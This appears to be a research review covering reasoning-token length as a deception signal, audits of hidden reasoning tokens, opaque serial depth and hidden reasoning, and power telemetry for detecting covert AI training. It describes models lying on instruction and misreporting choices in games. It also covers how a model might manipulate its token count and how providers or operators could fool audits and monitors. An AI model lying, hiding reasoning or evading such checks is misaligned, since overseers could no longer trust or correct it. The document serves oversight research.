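| Model | Truthful compared with lying | Truthful compared with indifferent | Lying compared with indifferent |
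|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 10.3% fewer tokens | 9.4% fewer | No significant difference |
| GPT-OSS | 50.9% fewer | 51.8% fewer | No significant difference |
| Qwen | 68.0% fewer | 75.3% fewer | Indifferent answers took 29.4% more |

These percentages compare geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very long responses. Gemma's percentages also exclude responses with no reasoning. Gemma skipped reasoning on 28.4% of questions under the truthful instruction, compared with 5.8% when lying and 8.2% when indifferent. The overall difference in its reasoning length between truth and lies was therefore larger than 10.3%.

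The effect held for most kinds of question, but not for Gemma's answers about facts and common opinion, where truthful and lying responses differed by a non-significant 1.6%.

Under the first two instructions, the models chose the correct answer at least 99.9% of the time when told to be truthful and a wrong one 96–98% of the time when told to lie. Morales and colleagues excluded the answers that broke the instruction. This is reasonable for comparing successful lies with truthful answers, but the excluded answers could have been informative. If a model told to lie reasoned at length and then told the truth, its high token count would have reflected the instruction rather than a false answer.

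### Why lying took longer

The reasoning text suggests several causes. A model told to lie often worked out the correct answer first, ruled it out, and then chose among the three wrong ones, sometimes looking for the most convincing. This resembles the explanation for why people take longer to lie, but it is also partly a product of the test, since lying gave the model three acceptable options instead of one.

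The models also used tokens to reason about the role itself. Qwen's reasoning, for instance, included questions about whether "always says what is actually false" applied to the choice of option and whether the instruction was a test of its safety rules. Morales and colleagues can't rule out that such confusion explains much of the difference. They took these examples from individual responses and did not measure how common each cause was.

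The results for indifference make the confusion explanation more plausible. Morales and colleagues had predicted that indifferent answers would take the fewest tokens, because a model with no regard for the truth doesn't need to work out what is true. Instead, these answers took about as many tokens as lies, or more. This may be partly because the prompt also told the model to think carefully, which conflicts with not caring about the answer.

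GPT-OSS's answers under the indifferent instruction were correct 76.1% of the time, yet they took about twice as many tokens as its answers under the truthful instruction. The false answers alone probably don't explain the difference. If the correct answers had been as short as those under the truthful instruction, the false ones would have had to be about 21 times as long. The token count therefore seems to have depended more on the unusual instruction than on whether the answer was false.

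Morales and colleagues describe their result as a proof of concept that does not yet establish the count as a detector of spontaneous deception. That is fair, because they showed that groups of responses differ but didn't test whether anyone could classify a single response.

### When models mislead without instruction

Taylor and Bergen (2025) come closer to testing unprompted deception in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* They had 18 models play simple games for points. In the main version, a model secretly chose option A or B, then sent the other player a message before that player chose. Nothing in the prompt told the model to mislead, but all the models sometimes announced one option after choosing the other. Most did so more often when it could win them points.

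The four models that wrote out their reasoning used more words before misrepresenting their choice than before reporting it accurately. This supports the findings of Morales and colleagues in a setting without instructions to lie, but Taylor and Bergen ran the analysis only after seeing the data. Taylor and Bergen suggest that training to be honest may conflict with training to reason well. The extra words could also come from the strategic thinking that a competitive game requires, which an honest player might need too.

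### Longer reasoning with more honesty

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found what looks like the opposite. The study presented models with dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would lose the user a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The model had to recommend either the honest option or the deceptive one.

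The models answered either immediately or after reasoning for a set length of 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. They recommended honesty about 80% of the time when answering immediately. Reasoning made them more likely to recommend it, and the effect generally grew with the length of the reasoning. Earlier studies found that people tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that honest answers are more stable than deceptive ones. Rewording the dilemma, repeating the run or adding noise to the model's internal calculations changed deceptive recommendations to honest ones far more often than the reverse. On this account, reasoning gives an unstable answer more chances to change, and the final answer is usually honest.

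They also argue that the reasoning text is a poor guide to the recommendation. They removed any open statement of the decision from the reasoning and had another model predict the decision from the rest. It correctly identified about 97% of the honest recommendations but only 53% of the deceptive ones, a rate they describe as no better than chance. The text is more informative than that description suggests. The balanced accuracy is 75%, and the model wrongly predicted deception in only about 3% of honest cases, so its predictions of deception were usually right.

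According to Morales and colleagues, an older hackathon report by Bakkireddy and Bakkireddy (2024) found a different pattern, with GPT-3.5 producing fewer tokens when it was deceptive than when it was truthful. GPT-3.5 wasn't a reasoning model, so the count covers the visible reply.

| Study | What differed between cases | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morales and colleagues | Instruction to be truthful, lie or disregard the truth | Reasoning tokens | More tokens under untruthful instructions |
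| Taylor and Bergen | Whether the model misreported its choice, without instruction | Words of reasoning | More words before misreporting |
| Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues | Length of reasoning, set by the researchers | Honest or deceptive recommendation | More honesty after longer reasoning |
| Bakkireddy and Bakkireddy | Whether the output was deceptive | Tokens in the visible reply | Fewer tokens when deceptive |

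These results are compatible. Morales and colleagues varied the instruction and measured how long the model reasoned, whereas Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues controlled the reasoning length and measured honesty. A model could need extra tokens to follow an order to lie and also become more honest when made to reason longer about a dilemma. The GPT-3.5 result concerns the length of the reply, not of the reasoning, and a false statement can easily be shorter than a true explanation.

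An overseer faces a different problem, because nobody has set the instruction or the length. They see a long count and want to know how likely the answer is to be untruthful. None of these studies measured that probability, and a long count can have many innocent causes. The question may be hard, the model may be repeating itself, or its instructions may conflict. The way a choice is presented may also affect the count. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run when one option was selected by default, possibly because it reasoned about the default.

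Difficulty alone can raise reasoning-token counts more than lying does. Qwen-3.5-9b used about three times as many tokens when lying as when telling the truth. In Davidson's study, the same model used about four times as many tokens on pairs of posts that contained the same slur as on other pairs.

### What a usable detector would need

A detector has to work on single answers, usually without a truthful answer to the same question for comparison. A difference between averages is not enough to show how well it would do. If the logarithms of the counts followed a bell curve with the same spread s under both instructions, the detector's AUC would be:

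AUC = Φ(d / (s√2))

Here d is the difference between the two average logarithms, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With a spread of 0.5, assumed for illustration, the differences that Morales and colleagues found between truth and lies would give an AUC of 0.56 for Gemma, 0.84 for GPT-OSS and 0.95 for Qwen. With a spread of 1, they would give 0.53, 0.69 and 0.79. Real counts don't fit bell curves exactly, but the example shows why variation between questions matters, since a mixture of easy and hard questions would widen the spread. If lies were rare, most answers flagged as lies could still be truthful, even with the highest of these AUCs.

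The detector would also have to catch deception that nobody requested. Taylor and Bergen's games begin to test this, but they cover only one narrow kind of misrepresentation. Morales and colleagues point out that a model trained to be untruthful might lie without much deliberation, because lying wouldn't conflict with its training. Its lies could then be as short as another model's honest answers.

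Researchers would need to develop the detector on one set of tasks and test it on others, because Gemma's lies took 22.7% more tokens than its truthful answers on rule-based questions but hardly any more on questions about facts and opinion. The test should include plenty of honest answers to hard questions. Otherwise, a detector that only detected difficulty could appear to detect lies. The test should also cover larger commercial models, since all three models in the untruthfulness study had open weights and two were small.

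Training can also change what a reasoning-token count indicates. Hu and Wang cite an experiment in which models learned to imitate the written reasoning of stronger ones. The imitators still produced long reasoning, but the average correlation between their token counts and human response times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the stronger models. Reasoning tokens cost money, so developers have a reason to train models to use fewer of them, which could unintentionally shrink the gap in token counts between truthful and untruthful answers. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated model might also learn to manipulate its count or to answer without writing any reasoning. A convincing test would therefore include models trained to keep their reasoning short and models rewarded for keeping its length the same whether or not they were lying.

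## What token counts misstate or leave out

A reasoning-token count can be wrong, and a customer who can't see the reasoning can't check the provider's number. Even a correct count shows only how many tokens the model wrote, not how much work went into each one.

### Bills that customers can't check

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, show the usage report for one maths question sent to OpenAI's o4-mini. The answer had 326 tokens, and the report listed 2,624 more for reasoning. The customer paid for all 2,950 but could see only 11% of them.

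*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for providers to hide a model's reasoning: competitors could train their own models on it, attackers could use it to get around safety measures, and it might contain private information. Some services return a summary, but this doesn't reveal how long the original was.

### Hashed records and predicted lengths

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, propose that an outside auditor check the count without reading the reasoning. The check has four steps:

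1. The provider splits the reasoning into blocks. Using software chosen by the auditor, it converts each token and each block into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The provider computes a hash of each token's record, which is a short code that changes if the record changes. It then hashes the codes in pairs, and the results in pairs, until a single code is left. The auditor keeps that code.
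3. The customer picks blocks at random. For each block, the provider reveals about a tenth of the records and the neighbouring codes needed to recompute the final one. A mismatch shows that a record has changed.
4. Two small classifiers judge whether the revealed tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.

Checking a record takes few codes because each round of hashing halves the number of codes, so a record of 4,096 tokens takes 12. The hashes expose a provider that claims more tokens than it recorded, and the relevance tests are meant to detect worthless text added to the record.

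CoIn works best against heavy overcharging. When a provider added three false tokens for every real one, its more sensitive version detected an average of 94.7% of cases for the easiest kind of false text to detect and 84.3% for the hardest. When only 10% of the tokens were false, the detection rate was 40.1%.

The relevance tests also wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine reasoning blocks when comparing them with the answer, and about 17% when comparing tokens with their block. The full audit combines several such tests, so its error rate will differ. Some of these errors are probably unavoidable, because models follow dead ends that have little to do with the final answer. An honest provider that fails the audit may have to show the customer its hidden text. CoIn also can't run unless the provider cooperates.

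PALACE, the system that Wang and colleagues built, doesn't need records of each reply. A small language model reads the question and the visible answer and predicts how many reasoning tokens came between them. The auditor then compares the prediction with the bill. The model learns from examples released by the provider, with separate adjustments for different subjects. In training, each prediction earns a reward of

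reward = max(0, 1 − |predicted length − true length| / true length)

A prediction of 1,500 tokens for reasoning that took 2,000 therefore earns 0.75.

Wang and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within 33% of the true length. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PALACE was correct for 88.4% of general questions, 63.8% of maths questions, 59.7% of medical questions and 58.4% of coding questions. An auditor who used the same 33% limit to flag suspicious bills would flag more than a third of accurate maths bills. Errors partly cancel over many requests, so the predicted total was within 5–8% of the true total for every subject except medicine, where it was off by about 17%. This makes PALACE more useful for checking a month's bill than a single reply, but it could easily miss a provider that added a few per cent to everything.

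### What the audits fail to prove

*Token Inflation*, published in May 2026, tested whether a dishonest provider could pass these audits. It also covered a statistical audit for services that show their reasoning. Token counts are uncertain even when the reasoning is visible, because the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way.

| Audit | What it checks | What a pass doesn't prove | Overstatement in the tests |
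|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether the recorded reasoning is relevant | That the model wrote it while answering | 1,469% on average |
| PALACE | Whether the count is close to a prediction | The actual length | 247% on average for affected replies |
| Statistical audit | Whether many counts are consistent overall | That each count is correct | 50.85% over 1,000 requests |

Hoque and colleagues call the difference between the second and third columns a "proxy gap". A provider can easily exploit the audits because it supplies most of the evidence and can often run the audit privately before submitting anything.

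An overstatement of 1,469% multiplies the count by 15.69, so a customer who owed $100 for reasoning would pay about $1,569. The 1,469% figure is an average for fairly short reasoning, roughly 500 to 1,800 tokens. Shorter reasoning generally left more room for inflation, so the multiple would probably be smaller for a task that took tens of thousands of tokens. The researchers used public datasets and didn't examine real bills, so the result isn't evidence that any company overcharges.

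Response time might expose very large overcharges. If a reply with 1,000 hidden tokens took 20 s, a bill for 15,690 tokens would imply a speed of about 785 tokens per second, more than 14 times what Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-6 Astra. But a provider could delay its replies to hide this, as it could to disguise a substituted model. An overstatement of 50% would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in speed.

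Auditors can make cheating harder by choosing CoIn's scoring software only after the provider has submitted its record. In a test, this reduced the share of fabricated reasoning that passed from 73% to at most 28%. Hoque and colleagues argue that a guarantee still requires evidence the provider doesn't control, such as a count made by trusted hardware.

In the simplest version, the hardware only counts the tokens and signs a receipt for each request. This would verify the count when the customer can see the text, but not for hidden reasoning, because the provider could give the counter text that the model never generated. The hardware would also have to certify that the model produced those tokens while answering that request, or the provider would have to supply a cryptographic proof of the computation. Hoque and colleagues haven't built either system.

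### Work inside a single pass

Even a correct token count doesn't measure how much computation went into each token. A Transformer, the standard design for language models, passes the text through its layers once to write a token, and every pass adds one to the count.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of how much sequential work a pass could contain. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computing steps, each depending on the one before, that a model can take without writing anything readable. Adding four numbers takes three additions but has a depth of only two, because the first two additions can happen at the same time. Adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

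Depth grows with the number of layers because each layer has to wait for the one before it. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give this approximation for a standard Transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the number of values that represent each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. Both logarithms are rounded up. If d is 4,096 and S is 131,072, each layer adds 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps. A model with 40 layers has a depth of 3,280, and one with 80 layers has twice that. Doubling the length of the text adds only one step per layer.

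Writing more reasoning tokens barely changes a model's opaque serial depth, the length of its longest hidden chain of computation. In a standard Transformer, results from the last layer can return to the first only as a token, which people can read, so the hidden chain ends there. If a model instead fed its internal activations back to the first layer, the chain could continue, and a thousand such steps would make the opaque serial depth about a thousand times larger.

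Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated depths of at most 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. These are upper bounds because the researchers measured one computation that gives the right result, and a shorter equivalent may exist. Finding the shortest is generally intractable.

The figures also depend on what counts as a step. Sheffield and colleagues allow a step to combine more operations, and their bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 1,954 instead of 4,490. Even Brown-Cohen and colleagues' software for automating their method gives results about 28% higher than their hand calculations. Comparisons between models therefore make sense only when both figures come from the same method.

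### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model, doesn't write one token at a time. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and lists of numbers that carry further information about the likely words, so the readable tokens are only part of what it passes on.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, compared its depth with that of the Gemma 4 model on which it is based:

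| Model | Upper bound on depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read its intermediate state | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

The last row assumes the worst case of 48 revisions. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would lower the ratio to roughly 7 to 10.

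Engels and colleagues tested which row applies by restricting the lists of numbers to information about a few likely tokens at each position. The model kept its scores on coding, maths and science tests when the lists covered only the eight most likely tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%. With the 3% limit, most of the remaining tokens were the final word, a similar word or a word that ended up nearby. With the top eight, many were hard to interpret, though often because the model already gave its first choice a high probability and the other seven were arbitrary.

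This is good evidence that the intermediate state is mostly readable in this model. It doesn't fully explain how the model reaches an answer, since any token can change at any revision and later words can influence earlier ones. Engels and colleagues warn that the result depends on how Google designed and trained DiffusionGemma, so a future model of the same kind could be much harder to read.

### A bound is not evidence of hidden reasoning

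A low upper bound on the number of dependent steps a model's design allows can rule out long hidden reasoning, but a high one shows only that such reasoning is possible.

Sheffield and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was unusually deep for its size, largely because each of its 61 layers performs two rescaling operations of about 100 steps each, adding about 12,200 steps in total. But each operation handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it can't be doing any reasoning worth worrying about.

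Evidence of hidden ability has to come from tests in which a model answers without writing out its reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) limited three models' answers to 32 tokens, and the models still scored 68–95% on MMLU and ARC, two sets of exam-style questions. They evidently didn't need to write out their reasoning for most of these questions. But many of the questions test knowledge more than step-by-step reasoning, so high scores are weak evidence of long hidden chains of reasoning. The limit also allows up to 32 passes through the model rather than one.

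Some ways of avoiding written reasoning don't increase depth. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on what a Transformer can do in one pass and applies them to models given meaningless filler before they answer. The filler lengthens the text, so the model can do more work in parallel, but it doesn't add passes. The same limits apply to models that learned from written reasoning and were then trained to answer directly. Models from before 2024 gained nothing from filler, but some newer ones solve more maths problems with it, so hidden ability can improve even when depth stays the same.

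*Think Fast* (Gould and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question more directly by estimating the length of the tasks that frontier models can complete without written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues welcome this kind of test but point out that a model may fail from lack of ability or lack of effort, and that extra training to bring out its best performance could teach it something new.

A successful test shows what a model can do when it has to answer immediately. To show that hidden reasoning matters in ordinary use, researchers would also have to find computation that changed an answer but was missing from the written reasoning.

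### Redwood's alternative

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the user to decide which parts of a computation are readable. Sheffield and colleagues, at the research group Redwood Research, wanted a rule that requires less judgement. Their measure, NLS depth, treats an intermediate output as readable only if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce that output by imitating material people can understand, such as text, code or images.
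- The developer hasn't added new symbols or lists of numbers whose meaning doesn't come from that material.
- The developer hasn't modified the model to use the output as a code for some other kind of data.

They also exclude any output that the developer trains as a continuous internal signal, by sending corrections from later steps back through it.

The main advantage of NLS depth is that a developer can calculate it before training, from the model's design, training plan and intended use, whereas tests of hidden ability require a finished model. Sheffield and colleagues want companies to report it because many dangerous tasks, such as planning a long act of sabotage, probably require many sequential steps. If a model can't do all of those steps internally, it has to write some of them down, where a monitor might catch them.

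The disadvantage is that the rule depends on where an output came from, not on whether anyone can still understand it, so reasoning that turned into gibberish during ordinary training would still count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this and recommend NLS depth as a complement to direct tests. The rule is stricter about DiffusionGemma, which it classes as deep because the model passes lists of numbers between revisions. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that methods for decoding such numbers can fully replace written reasoning, and they expect these methods to work less well on larger models.

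By this measure, standard models have deepened slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning whose depth exceeded 17,000, and depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. A model that uses 16 times as many parameters per token would be about twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to double every three to four years.

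A looped Transformer's depth could grow much faster because the model runs some or all of its layers several times before writing each token. Four loops through the whole model would roughly quadruple the depth without adding to the token count. In September 2026, press reports suggested that OpenAI's Astra used such a design. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Redwood paper, as saying that this, if true, "may be the single worst development" for AI safety to date.

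OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also said the company was committed to keeping its models' written reasoning interpretable, according to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026).

Pachocki's figure rules out an enormous increase in depth, but Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, if those were somewhat shallower than GPT-4. OpenAI's own tests found Astra's written reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Greater depth could be a cause, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell.

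## Power and hardware readings as a check on declared computing

If governments agreed to limit AI training, they would face the same problem as customers who can't check their token counts, but on a larger scale. An operator might declare that its chips only answer users' questions, but refuse to hand over its code, its weights or its users' data. An inspector would then need another way to confirm that none of the chips were secretly training a new model. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested whether power draw and other hardware readings could be used for this.

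### What training looks like from outside

A chip that trains a language model repeats a step with three phases. The forward pass runs text through the model, the backward pass computes how each weight should change to improve the model's predictions, and the optimizer update changes the weights. Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only forward passes.

Training on a text takes about three times as much energy as running inference on it, because training adds a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). But total energy alone isn't enough to identify training, because an inference service that processes three times as much text could use the same amount.

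The pattern of power use over time is more informative. The optimizer update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so power dips briefly. When many chips train one model together, they also exchange results at each step, and their combined power rises and falls about once a second.

### An outside probe on one chip

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, and recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work. The GPU was training a model in 510 of them, running inference in 170, and doing other work, such as sorting numbers, in 250. The AI traces came from 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters.

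The detector sorted the traces into the three classes with 97% accuracy, even though it was tested on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The probe took about 10 million readings per second, but accuracy was still about 95% with 1/256 as many readings.

They then disguised training as inference in four different ways and recorded 680 more traces. They tested the detector on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time but the fourth only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the dip left by the optimizer update raised that to at least 98%. They devised the rule for this disguise, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well the detector would handle an unfamiliar one.

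The disguises were expensive. On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the cost, they slowed training by 28–69%.

The main gap in the test is that the inference traces contained only prefill and no decoding, which loads a GPU differently.

### Readings that the chip reports about itself

Rahman and Tajdari used telemetry instead of a probe. Their software recorded power draw, temperature, memory use and similar quantities from NVIDIA GPUs once a second, without slowing the chips. The researchers ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop model to current data-centre chips. Their detector distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

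Over five rounds, they invented new disguises and retrained the detector on them. The detector's average accuracy on kinds of disguise it hadn't seen was 95.2%, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed with knowledge of how it worked. It detected 43–87% of the disguises designed with that knowledge. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several GPUs, which is encouraging because large training runs need many GPUs.

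Both studies' methods were highly accurate on ordinary work but weaker against the hardest disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp's method needed a shorter recording, but the two studies used different chips and disguises, so the figures don't show which method is better.

False alarms would be a problem for continuous monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari's detector wrongly flagged 3.06% of the 30-second windows in which no training took place. A day has 2,880 windows, so at that rate a GPU that never trained anything would set off about 88 false alarms a day. An inspector would have to wait for several alarms in a row before acting.

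A cloud company can rely on telemetry to check a customer because it controls the machine. A regulator checking the cloud company can't, because the company controls the software that reports the readings. The company could invent readings or replay a recording of permitted work, and a better detector wouldn't solve that problem.

Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that the chip has tamper-resistant hardware, which trusted token counts would also require, and that it signs its readings and runs monitoring software the operator can't replace. An outside probe avoids the problem because the inspector owns it. But someone has to enter the building to install it and protect it from tampering, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the regulator would probably need a continuous presence on site.

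### Timed tests for untrusted machines

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) considers an inspector who can trust neither the GPU nor the computer that controls it. The inspector sends the machine a task of known difficulty and times the answer. The answer arrives late if other work is competing for the same parts of the chip.

Three of the four tests measure how long a calculation takes. One calculation suits many processors working at once, one has steps that must run in order, and one uses the matrix multiplication that language models depend on. All three took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU.

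The fourth test checks memory. The inspector stores a large block of random data on the GPU and later, at unpredictable times, asks for a result that depends on it. On an NVIDIA H100 with a 60-gigabyte block, the result took over 350 ms longer when the data was in the computer's main memory instead of the GPU's own. A model with 72 billion parameters took up enough GPU memory to push some of the data out, and the delay revealed this.

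These tests show that something else is using the chip, but they don't identify it. The competing models were running inference, so the experiments provide no evidence that the tests can distinguish inference from training. Monfared and colleagues also haven't set thresholds or measured error rates. The calculation tests draw extra power and slow legitimate work. The memory test has little effect on either, but it takes up most of the GPU's memory.

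### How much hidden work a power meter can miss

An agreement might limit the amount of computing as well as the kind. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work a chip could do without its energy use looking suspicious. The total energy is:

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀

C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r₁ and r₂ are the energy per operation of each type, and E₀ is overhead such as idle power. The inspector sees only the total energy, E.

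Power readings are an imprecise check on declared computing because the energy per operation varies. On an NVIDIA A100, it varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format (how precisely the chip stores each number) and by nearly 2 with the data. Even an inspector who knows the declared format has to accept a range of energies for the same declared work, and hidden work can go undetected if the total energy stays within that range.

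The upper bound on hidden work, β, is the smaller of two limits:

β = min[ (h(r_max − r_min) + e₀) / r₂ , (1 − h)γ ]

The first comes from energy and the second from the time the chip has left. Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation. The uncertainty in overhead per operation at full capacity is e₀, and γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared work's format.

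The measured range for declared work was 1.09 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The overhead uncertainty was about 0.13, hidden work took at least 0.51, and γ was 2. In the worst case, declared work uses 42% of capacity, and both limits are about 1.16:

(0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) / 0.51 ≈ 1.16

0.58 × 2 = 1.16

The meter therefore can't rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times what the whole chip could do in the declared format. This bound combines several worst cases that might never occur together. In real runs that used the same energy as runs with no hidden work, the researchers hid work worth up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true limit lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

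Further information lowers the bound. Each row of this table keeps the conditions above it:

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Upper bound on hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy that the declared work should take, from running it again | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two language-model configurations that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
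| The chip was never cold and unused during the period | 0.059 |

The bound falls to 0.34 only if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed, and no method of establishing that without trusting the operator is ready to use. Otherwise, the bound stays at about 1. The last two rows depend on assumptions about what the operator would want to hide. The researchers measured energy with the A100's own counter. An outside meter would have its own errors and would also include the energy used by cooling and power conversion, which would raise the bound.

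### Checking against a recording of permitted work

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method in which an inspector records a chip's current during declared work and later flags anything that doesn't resemble the recording. The method needs no examples of forbidden work.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the electrical current drawn by one H200 GPU running a small model with 168 million parameters. Kimpson's detection system flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3.0 s.

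The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated tokens for less than half an hour. There were no false alarms during token generation, but that period was so short that the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour. The test included no declared prefill.

The method also depends on a complete and honest recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of later idle time, which an inspector would notice immediately. The problem was much harder to spot when idle time was missing from the data used to model declared work but present in the data used to set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. Training during the recording period can make the monitor miss episodes in the same way.

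An inspector therefore can't treat a lack of alerts from the monitor as a sign of compliance. Kimpson recommends supervising the reference recordings and testing the monitor on known training runs. The recordings should also cover several days, because in one check a monitor using a single day's recordings wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

Kimpson also ran Gargiulo and Kulp's two published detectors on the new recordings, which came from the same type of GPU. The detector trained only on ordinary work flagged 2.4% of declared prefill as training but completely missed one of three hidden training runs. The detector also trained on disguised work caught all three but flagged every window of declared prefill. The 97% accuracy in the original study is therefore a poor guide to how a detector would perform on another operator's work, even on the same type of GPU.

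An alarm from Kimpson's system means only that the work wasn't declared. Its alarm was on almost constantly during undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also flagged a training run that discarded every weight update, so the model learned nothing.

All these readings classify workloads, and nobody has shown that they can reveal a model's intentions. Training a model to deceive users would involve the same three phases as training it to help them, and probably much the same power draw.

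### From one chip to a whole building

A power meter for a whole data centre is easier to install than a probe on every GPU, but it mixes the signals from many jobs. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this case in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looking for the roughly once-a-second power cycle of a large training run. This cycle drifts as chips slow down or change temperature. A detector that searched for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs without drift but only 23% of runs with moderate drift.

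They therefore adapted a sonar method that tracks a changing frequency. With five-minute recordings, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Two meter readings a second were enough, but detection fell to 33% at one reading a second.

The most effective of the eight disguises tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the detector caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Longer monitoring wouldn't have helped detect some of the other disguises. In a small experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, the most effective disguise also required 93% more computation to train the model to the same standard. The increase could be quite different for a frontier model.

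The main reason for caution is that the results come from a simulation. The researchers had no measurements from a real data centre, and they had to design the inference signal themselves. They also assumed that one job accounted for 90% of the peak AI power, which makes its cycle easier to find. Other repetitive work, such as processing a large batch of documents, might produce a similar cycle.

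An agreement might also allow small training runs. The detector would find those too, but it couldn't measure their size. The inspector would then have to estimate the amount of computing from energy use, which gives only loose bounds.

### The case for using these checks in agreements

Inspectors can't verify an AI agreement just by counting chips, because the same chips can train a banned model or serve ordinary customers. They also need some evidence of what the chips are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) argues that the "dual-use nature" of computing power is much greater than that of nuclear material.

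Evidence from power and hardware readings needn't be perfect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a form of accounting in which an operator lists what its chips did and inspectors verify as much of the list as they can. The operator passes if the unverified chip-hours are too few for a banned training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six separate layers of verification, one of which uses sensors outside the chips, so a cheating operator would have to get past several kinds of evidence.

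Hardware readings could also support less drastic agreements. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computing by type and publish the totals, so outsiders could see how much goes to making models more capable. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

Better verification tools could reduce the economic damage of a stricter agreement, such as a pause on training. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author claims no expertise, argues that a pause today would probably mean shutting down data centres, and that verification tools would let them reopen.

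### Objections

The most serious objection is that governments could disguise their computing better than researchers can. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that classifying a chip's work from its power draw was "likely difficult" against a well-resourced state. The 2026 results are more encouraging, but the researchers designed the disguises themselves, without a state's resources. Scher and Thiergart also expected most verification methods to need years of development, although physical inspections could often substitute for them.

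The studies measure the burden a disguise places on the operator much more carefully than the burden a check would place on the inspector. Metering the whole building takes little equipment but can't show what each chip is doing. Putting a probe on every GPU gives more detail, but someone would have to install, calibrate and guard thousands of probes.

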